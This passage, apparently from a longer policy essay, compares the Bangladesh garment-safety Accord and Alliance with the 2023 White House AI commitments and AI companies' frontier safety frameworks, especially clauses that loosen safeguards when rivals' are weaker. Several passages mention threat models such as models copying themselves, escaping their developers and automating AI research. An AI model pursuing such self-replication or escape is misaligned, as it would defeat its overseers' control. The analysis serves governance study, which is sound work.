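Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, give figures for the end of both programs. By 2018 the Accord had inspected more than 2,000 factories and found over 150,000 hazards, and factories had fixed nearly 90 percent of those found in the first round of inspections. The Alliance had completed more than 900 inspections, and in December 2018 it reported that 428 factories had finished every important item on their repair plans. It had also offered fire safety training at over 1,000 sites, and its telephone helpline, open to workers in any industry, took about 5,200 calls a month. The Accord's complaints system received over 900 formal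 safety complaints in total, a narrower category than helpline calls, which can be about anything.

These figures don't show which code led to more repairs, because the Accord's percentage counts hazards and the Alliance's total counts finished factories. A factory that has fixed 95 of its 100 hazards raises the first number but adds nothing to the second. Work at the shared factories also appears in both records, so an order from the Accord's inspector could improve the Alliance's results, and vice versa.

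The Accord could also have unsafe buildings evacuated. In March 2014 its engineers judged that the building housing the Softex factory might collapse, and the workers left. Twelve days later they received the wages they were owed plus three months' pay. The Accord required full pay for up to six months in such cases, whereas the Alliance paid half the wages from a limited fund.

James, Miles and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*, found that inspections under the Accord could produce good results even without strong support from public regulators. Donaghey and Reinecke conclude that company-led programs can solve problems effectively in the short run, but that building long-term capacity to involve workers requires worker representation. This conclusion is a reasonable reading of two codes that both led to many building repairs. It also means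 that, at least up to 2018, the codes probably differed less in their results than in their texts.

### The retailers' case

The retailers argued that their design suited the problem. Borrowing is expensive in Bangladesh, and the factory owners' associations had asked for cheaper credit, so the Alliance offered loans. In its agreement, the Alliance promised quick, "non-bureaucratic" work and held that factory owners and the Bangladeshi government were ultimately responsible for safety. If foreign companies took over that responsibility, there might be nobody to take it on after they left. In February 2014, before anyone had brought an arbitration, New York University's center thought that the similarities between the codes outweighed the differences, and doubted that the Accord's penalties were much heavier than the Alliance's exit fees.

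The American companies also feared that the Accord would expose them to excessive legal liability. They presumably worried less about arbitration than about injured workers using the same promises to sue in American courts, which would explain why the Alliance's text rules out rights for third parties. More than twenty American companies signed the Accord anyway. Anupindi's committee at Michigan, which spoke to both sides, concluded that neither fees nor legal concerns were real obstacles to signing either code.

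The argument about credit is a good reason to offer loans, but it doesn't explain why members don't have to offer any. Similarly, the fear of lawsuits by outsiders doesn't explain why the members also waived their claims against each other.

### How much authorship explains

The two codes had largely the same requirements for factories. Both required inspections to a common standard, repairs on a schedule, and safety committees on which workers held at least half the seats. They differed on who pays, when a brand must stop buying from a factory, and who can enforce the promises. Brands' and workers' interests conflict on those points, so we would expect this pattern if unions' helping to write a code made a difference.

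Companies chose which code to join. Those that objected to binding duties turned down the Accord and then wrote the Alliance's code without them, so the authorship was partly a result of what the companies already wanted. Without the Alliance, some of its members might have signed the Accord, and others might have signed nothing, leaving up to 400 factories that only the Alliance covered without a program.

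Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records to identify 1,356 firms that imported Bangladeshi clothing into the United States and see which had joined. Only 24 were linked to the Accord and 29 to the Alliance, and one of these, Fruit of the Loom, was in both. Large importers, publicly traded firms, and firms with brands or shops that consumers know were more likely to join. A firm based in the United States had about a seventh of the odds of signing the Accord that an otherwise similar foreign firm had. Nationality made no clear difference to the odds of joining the Alliance.

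About 96 percent of the importers joined neither code, though some were shipping companies or small wholesalers. As in Olson and Zeckhauser's model of alliances, those with the most at stake carried the cost. According to New York University's center, the Alliance's members accounted for 90 percent of Bangladesh's garment exports to the United States. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of those exports to signatories of either code, but they treat this as a lower bound because importers often hide their names in customs filings.

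The company-written code also became stricter. On March 3, 2014, Anupindi's committee criticized the Alliance for not guaranteeing workers the right to refuse dangerous work, and recommended that Michigan's clothing licensees join the Accord or prove that they had an equally good plan. Four weeks later, *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) added that right. The Alliance later began publishing its inspection reports too. A rival code with better terms gave critics something specific to demand, though the timing doesn't prove that Michigan caused the change. But the retailers didn't add a duty to pay for repairs or a right for workers to bring claims.

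### What replaced them

The Alliance closed on December 31, 2018. In March 2019 several former members and other brands founded Nirapon, a locally managed organization, to take over some of the Alliance's monitoring and training.

The Accord's members had agreed on a successor, but in 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the program to shut down. The Supreme Court suspended the order. The government said its own regulators were ready to take over, and some factory owners complained that the brands had never provided enough money for repairs. The owners could also fairly object to how the Accord was drafted, since it gave workers and brands an equal say but gave owners none.

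A new body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RMG is short for "ready-made garment"), now runs the inspections in Bangladesh. The council's *Governance* page lists 18 directors, six each from brands, unions and local factory owners. If the brands and the owners agree, they outnumber the unions two to one. Clean Clothes Campaign has criticized how the owners, sometimes with the support of some brands, have used their seats since 2020.

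The brands' commitments continue under the International Accord, whose Bangladesh agreement (2023) requires factories to take part fully in the council's inspections, repairs, training and complaints process. In September 2026 the International Accord reached 300 signatory brands, its highest number so far (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). In early 2014, when the retailers were defending their separate code, the original Accord had about half as many.

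## The 2023 White House commitments and the models they left out

Brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord could end up before an arbitrator. When AI developers made their first major safety promises to a government, nobody set up anything of the kind. On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. In short, the companies promised to:

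- test models for dangers such as help with building weapons, partly by having people attack them (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark sound and images that their AI systems generate
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
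- do research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised in an interview to enforce the commitments with "every lever that we have in the federal government". But WOUB, a public radio station in Ohio, reported that there was no exact outline for holding a company to account.

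### Who chose the words

Public accounts don't make clear how much of the text the companies wrote. A White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), records that President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. The White House then hosted a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. It also consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president, described a "White House-led process" in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, which reprints the July text, also credits the White House with coordinating it. But Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said of the companies' role in American AI policy, "They're actually making the rules,"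 in TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*.

The July signatories probably count as drafters either way. The White House needed their consent, so each of them could object to a sentence it disliked. One detail also reads like a company's suggestion. The promise to mark AI-generated sound leaves out "the default voices of AI assistants", an exception more likely to occur to a firm that sells a voice assistant than to a government official. (It's a reasonable exception, since people usually know when they are talking to one.)

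The September text, published as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has several qualifications that the July text lacks. Companies are to consider the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new sentence recognizes that companies' responsibilities differ with their roles. This recognition suits signatories such as Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The September text also makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to "contractual obligations", a qualification that is harder to defend because a company chooses which contracts it signs.

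### The two scope clauses

Five of the eight commitments apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than" a stated benchmark. These five cover testing, protecting weights, rewarding reports of flaws, marking content and publishing reports. The benchmark was "the current industry frontier" in the July text and "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment" in the September text.

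The July text also names products that fall below its threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. Four of the seven signatories therefore had a product excluded by name. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the clause also excluded any other system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently specialized systems.

Suppose a single scale measured how powerful models are, and the best model on the market scored 100. Whether the five commitments cover a company's new chatbot depends on the chatbot's score and on which text the company signed. Under the September text, it also depends on what the company had made before.

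| Company's best earlier model | Chatbot scores 80, July text | Chatbot scores 80, September text | Chatbot scores 110, July text | Chatbot scores 110, September text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, on the market | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 100, on the market | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 120, never released | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

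The July and September texts differ mainly in the top row. Under the July text, a company that is catching up has no obligations for its 80-point chatbot, even though it is the best model that company has made. The September text requires tests and a report for the same chatbot. Neither text covers an 80-point chatbot from the market leader, such as a cheaper version of its main product.

The bottom row depends on a small change of wording. The July examples compare a new model with "currently released" ones, while the September clause compares it with whatever the company has "produced". Under a literal reading of the September clause, a company with a 120-point model in its laboratory could release a 110-point one without having to test it, even if it were better than anything on the market. The White House is very unlikely to have intended this, and the September signatories probably did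 not have such a model in 2023.

The word "current" is harder to interpret. If it refers to the day of signing, the threshold stays at its 2023 level, and most new flagship models soon exceed it through ordinary progress. If it refers to the day of release, the threshold keeps rising, and the July text covers only a model more powerful than every other model on the market. The list of named products favors the fixed threshold, as does the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), which took the clause to mean models more powerful than any then released. Neither text makes anyone responsible for deciding.

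### Did the July signatories let themselves off?

The July clause resembles the one that exempted the batteries Alder was already selling. A decent argument for the July clause is that companies can't do pre-release testing on models they have already released, and that the most worrying new dangers should come from the most capable new models.

That argument works for testing but less well for some other duties. GPT-4's weights could still be stolen in August 2023, but the promise to protect weights didn't cover them. OpenAI had commercial reasons to guard them anyway, but the same was true of its next model. People can also make deceptive pictures with an image generator no better than DALL-E 2, so a model's power is a poor guide to whether its pictures need to be marked as AI-generated.

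Still, the July clause didn't favor the strongest companies over the weaker ones. OpenAI was more likely than Inflection to pass the frontier and become subject to the duties, while a company further behind could keep releasing models without triggering them. As in the alliances Olson and Zeckhauser described, the leaders had most of the obligations. A leader concerned only with its competitors would have preferred the September clause, which covers the models rivals use to catch up.

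Comparing the two groups makes a better case for self-exemption. If each company is bound only by the text it signed, a September signatory has to test and report on a new model that beats its own best but not the industry frontier, and a July signatory doesn't. The July signatories had presumably had more influence over the wording. But there's an innocent explanation for the difference. If the bar had stayed at the industry frontier, few if any September signatories would have had any obligations for their next model, and the White House would have gained eight signatories committed to almost nothing. It's also uncertain whether the July clause still applied to the first seven companies. The researchers who later scored the companies describe the September wording as a modification of the commitments' scope, while OpenAI's page keeps the July wording.

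Some gaps in the commitments were unrelated to scope. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies never explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model. Under the eight commitments, a company could find a model dangerous in testing, report the finding and still release the model. The companies also didn't settle when to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant. In the Magdeburg experiment, the lowest proposal bound every member of a coalition. A text that needs seven companies' consent is likely to be similarly limited by what the least willing company will accept.

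### A promise that ends when a law begins

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This makes some sense, because it spares them two sets of rules on the same subject. The government also meant the arrangement to be temporary. In a preamble to the July text, the White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and Zients told Axios (2023) that legislation would be needed.

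The clause doesn't specify which country's regulations count, how many of the eight subjects they must cover, or who decides. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* called the timing of federal regulation an open question and noted that a European law was still under negotiation. If a legislature required testing for weapons risks but did nothing about watermarks, a company could argue that only its promise to test had lapsed, or that the whole list had. Because the new rules need only cover the same issues, a law that demanded less than the commitments could still end them.

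Companies that found the commitments burdensome had a reason to welcome a mild law, while those that found them easy had a reason to want no law. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) warned that the commitments were much weaker than several bills then before Congress and could become an excuse for delaying those bills. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues make such an effect plausible, since the signatories included most of the best-known developers. Congress had passed no such law when Apple signed a year later, but it might not have passed one even without the commitments.

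### Scoring the signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked what the companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it did what the wording required, and 0 otherwise. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship.

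The four researchers used only what companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promise to "empower" safety teams.

The figures here are from the conference paper published in October 2025.

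| Group | Companies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 signatories | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 signatories | 8 | 44.6% |
| Apple (July 2024) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0. The overall mean is 53.3 percent in the paper's results, 54 percent in its abstract, and 52 or 53 percent in other versions.

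The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports can't average more than 17.) The average score for rewarding people who report flaws was 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

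The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for safety research and standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the July announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its six members had the six highest scores.

### What the scores say about self-exemption

The July signatories scored much higher than the companies that joined later. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, that the July signatories wrote rules for others to follow and ignored those rules themselves.

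The scores don't count very heavily as evidence of what companies did, because they measure what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish what they were doing. A zero for protecting model weights may mean poor security, or good security that the company prefers not to describe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some duties fit some companies badly. The scoring treats poor fit inconsistently. A company that makes no image or sound models gets full credit for marking their output, while one that develops hardly any models can get zero for protecting their weights. Forum membership also raised a company's score directly, since it was the main way to earn the point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that is one indicator out of 30 and can't explain a gap of 34 points.

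A company can also score well while falling short of a commitment. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported an assessment by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher. He found that OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models, although the commitment covers them. Five months later, Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties. The program may have changed by then, or their standard may have been more lenient. Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

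The July signatories may also have scored well because the commitments described what they already did. Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices fit the text better. For example, one commitment was to "establish or join a forum" for sharing standards, and four signatories announced the Forum within a week, so they must have been preparing it when they made the promise. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow duty, and keeping it is weak evidence of restraint.

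Inflection is a partial check on these explanations, though it is only one company. It signed in July but did not join the Forum during the period studied, and it scored 36.7 percent, the same as Palantir and Scale AI. If Inflection helped shape the text, that didn't guarantee it a good score. The Forum's members were mostly much larger companies with more staff to write safety documents, which may explain more of the gap than the date of signing does.

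Scoring of this kind could not detect an exemption in the scope clause. A July signatory that released ten models just below the frontier without testing any of them would have broken no promise. It would also have lost no points, provided its flagship model met the commitments.

### After 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The companies' commitments were not part of that order and, as Wang and colleagues note, survived its revocation, but they became less prominent. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported progress on pledges from two international summits, at Bletchley in England and in Seoul.

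A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the web page where it tracked its promises. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that this "isn't a change in substance" and that the company still followed them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By August 2025 the commitments were back, fourth on a list of eight. Anthropic also labels each of its practices with the pledges it is meant to fulfill, but none of those labels included the 2023 White House commitments, either then or in July 2026. This makes it harder for an outsider to check whether Anthropic has kept those commitments, though it isn't evidence of a breach, because the pledges overlap a good deal.

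Companies could now argue that the lapse clause has ended the 2023 commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and a European code of practice, and Anthropic has had a separate framework for the California law since December 2025. Anthropic's framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, which overlap with the 2023 promise to test models but barely with the promise to study bias. The White House, under a different president, also produced a new framework and accord in 2026. Nobody has the job of ruling on whether the commitments have lapsed, so a company that wanted to be free of them could decide for itself that they have.

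## Company safety frameworks that loosen when a rival's safeguards are weaker

The White House commitments asked every company to make roughly the same promises, while the Frontier AI Safety Commitments let each company write its own. Sixteen AI companies signed the latter at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have signed since. The signatories agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

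*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A typical framework sets thresholds for capabilities such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. If a new model crosses a threshold in the company's tests, the company adds safeguards before releasing it or, for the worst dangers, before training it further. The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

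Companies that already had a safety framework had to do little to meet the Seoul pledge. When OpenAI reported on its Seoul commitments in February 2025, it cited its Preparedness Framework from December 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was even older. The pledge probably had more effect on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the follow-up summit in Paris.

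### What the clauses allow

At least six companies' frameworks refer to competitors' models, some only by implication, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). These companies consider marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what would exist without it, which depends on the baseline used. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for instance, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't change the baseline. If the baseline is whatever rivals offer today, each careless release makes every other company's models look safer.

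OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* had no competitor clause, but the April 2025 version does. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area OpenAI tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that improves itself) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

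Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". That summary omits the framework's fairly demanding conditions for doing so. The framework also has a second route to looser safeguards, with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well rivals guard their models. OpenAI could therefore find its safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's are weak, without declaring an adjustment. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so the comparison might still become public.

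Anthropic's clause has become broader. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

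Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is relatively small, the report must compare rivals' models and safeguards with Anthropic's, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, and so would presumably decide what counts as major.

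Google DeepMind changed the wording of its safety framework twice in 2025. In February it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. In September it dropped that sentence but said it might lower the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the September version also added a provision allowing the company to justify releases by comparison with competitors.

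| Company and date of text | What matters about rivals | Who decides | What the company must publish if it relies on this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | Leadership, on internal advice | The change, and support for the claim that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's share relatively small | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if the argument is major | The comparison, its role in the decision, the benefits, and efforts to get regulation |
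| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | An unnamed "governance function" | Nothing specified in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | A leadership team | Nothing specified in the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including models anyone can download, already give similar help | Senior executives | Nothing specified in the clause |
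| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools already give similar help | Senior executives | Nothing specified in the clause |

Meta built the comparison with other models into its threshold, so it doesn't need permission to relax its safeguards. A model reaches Meta's "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Amazon's framework is weaker evidence of a competitor clause, since it gives a search engine as its example of an existing tool and doesn't mention rivals' models.

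Williams and colleagues list no such provision for Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI or Shanghai AI Lab, which they count as a thirteenth company with a framework. Lacking such a clause doesn't make a framework stricter, because a company whose duties are vague has little need for an exception to them.

### The argument for relaxing

Only OpenAI and Anthropic give reasons for their clauses in any detail. Combined with the competitive worry behind the clauses, those reasons form roughly the following argument. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model provides it, so a company prevents very little by refusing if a rival's equally capable model helps freely. Refusing also puts a careful company at a disadvantage, and if it falls behind, it will have less influence over how AI develops. So when a rival's safeguards are weak, the company may as well relax its own.

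The company first has to know that the rival's model is equally capable, which companies find hard to judge even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Under a competitor clause, uncertainty could instead make a company less careful, because rivals tend to exaggerate in their publicity and the company might overestimate their models. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, but rivals have no obligation to cooperate.

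The company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Many safeguards are invisible from outside, and a company may keep them secret for security reasons. Two companies can also get equal protection from different methods. In the lawsuit experiments, people who knew which side they were on found the evidence for it more convincing, and engineers comparing their own filters with a competitor's are in a similar position. The comparison is easiest when the rival has released its model's weights for anyone to download. Google DeepMind's clause on security is reasonable in that case, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than a free one.

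The would-be attacker also has to know about the weaker model and be able to switch to it. That is often true, but some attackers will know only the famous chatbot they already use, and a downloaded model may require hardware and skill they don't have. Attackers can also use two models together. Williams and colleagues cite work by Jones and others (2024) on combining models, and think a second unguarded model would probably add something to the first.

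Even if all this holds, the argument covers only deliberate misuse. Bad medical advice harms the people who receive it, so a second careless chatbot harms a second group of users. The argument fits loss of control even less well, because the risk that a rival's model might escape its developers doesn't make another company's model any less likely to escape. OpenAI's clause nevertheless extends to self-improving AI. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise should prevent the clause's use there, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition is met.

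The claim about influence is harder to test. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and colleagues reply that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for future laws. Both could be true, depending on how much a company holds back. A year's pause might ruin it, but keeping a filter on questions about pathogens probably wouldn't.

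OpenAI provided some evidence of how much restraint sets a developer back in August 2026, when it suspected that a forthcoming model called Astra had Critical cyberattack capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release with stronger protections. OpenAI evidently remained among the leaders despite these measures, but this is a single case, and OpenAI had more money to absorb the delay than most of its competitors.

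Other industries do compare risks, but usually to keep standards up. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do find similar reasoning in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory working with a common virus may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, while AI companies mostly judge the added risk themselves.

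### Four negligible shares

Suppose one company releases a model without safeguards against misuse, creating a 1 percent chance of a serious attack each year. Each further unguarded model adds only 0.2 percentage points, since most attackers already have what they need. Four other companies have competitor clauses and relax their safeguards one after another.

| Company that relaxes | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase relative to the risk just before |
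|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Second | 1.2% | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Third | 1.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 1.8% | 12.5% |

Each company calls its 0.2-point increase negligible, but together the companies have raised the risk by 80 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack rises from 9.6 percent to 16.6 percent. The excuse also becomes easier for each successive company to make, because the same 0.2 points are added to a larger total. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

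The loosening is also hard to reverse. If the company that started it now adds proper safeguards, four unguarded models remain and the yearly risk falls only to 1.6 percent. That company can truthfully say that its own share is just 0.2 points. OpenAI's clause sets no date by which the company must restore its safeguards, and after a few rounds of loosening, no company would have much reason to restore its safeguards first.

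A fixed baseline would help, because if every company had to count all the relaxation since the first unguarded release, the fourth would have to justify an increase of 0.8 points. An industry-wide limit would be stricter, but someone would have to divide it among the companies. Unless the limit was divided, a limit of 1.5 percent would let the first two companies relax their safeguards but not the third, so each would have a reason to relax before the others.

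Some courts reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it. Courts in some jurisdictions still hold all five liable, because otherwise nobody would have to pay.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose two careful companies stop 95 and 90 percent of dangerous requests, and a careless one stops 40 percent. Both careful companies could drop to 41 percent and still meet the requirement. The only other limit is OpenAI's judgment about overall risk, and in the example above each company's judgment was defensible.

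### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version lists both side by side for four dangers, three of which appear here in shortened form.

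| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams can't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much tighter security |
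| Automating AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behavior, and outside review of risk reports | A strong argument that nobody, from a hostile state to the company's own chief executive, can cause a catastrophe with it |

The columns nearly match for the first danger, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. They differ most for the last, where Anthropic writes that it alone can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. So the company's firmest promises are to do what it already does. That's partly unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to meet the hardest standard, but it also means that the unconditional promises require little extra from Anthropic.

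An appendix adds conditional commitments, mainly about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show this, it will match them, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, which seems the most likely of the three situations, nothing in the appendix requires a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases beyond the first two.

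The second promise resembles the all-or-nothing clause in the five-firm model because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Unlike that clause, it doesn't require competitors to sign anything, and a law could satisfy its condition by forcing everyone to meet the standard. Anthropic says it would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers, including its own. The recommendations bind nobody for now, so Anthropic hasn't excused itself from a duty its rivals have, though it would have if it had sought a law with an exception for itself.

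Anthropic says it rewrote its policy in 2026 because total risk depends on several developers, so one company's restraint could leave the world less safe if the others carried on. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It describes the old policy as a promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did, but the old text was looser than that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it still contains the competitor clause from October 2024, an exception that the 2026 rewrite made the general rule.

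The critics mostly object to the broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the old policy the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made, and quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. But Gallagher also thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to Anthropic's explanation.

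Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. In Gallagher's account, he said the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could mean a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. The timing makes that pressure plausible. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. A company would want to change such a rule before it applied whether it sincerely thought the rule would do harm or just wanted to avoid a slowdown.

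In exchange, outsiders get more information. The risk reports must cover absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and Anthropic promises to admit when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if the model's share of the total risk is small. About once a year, an outside organization will review compliance, but it will check only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Full outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge it. The Trust can also request a review.

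### Freedom to revise

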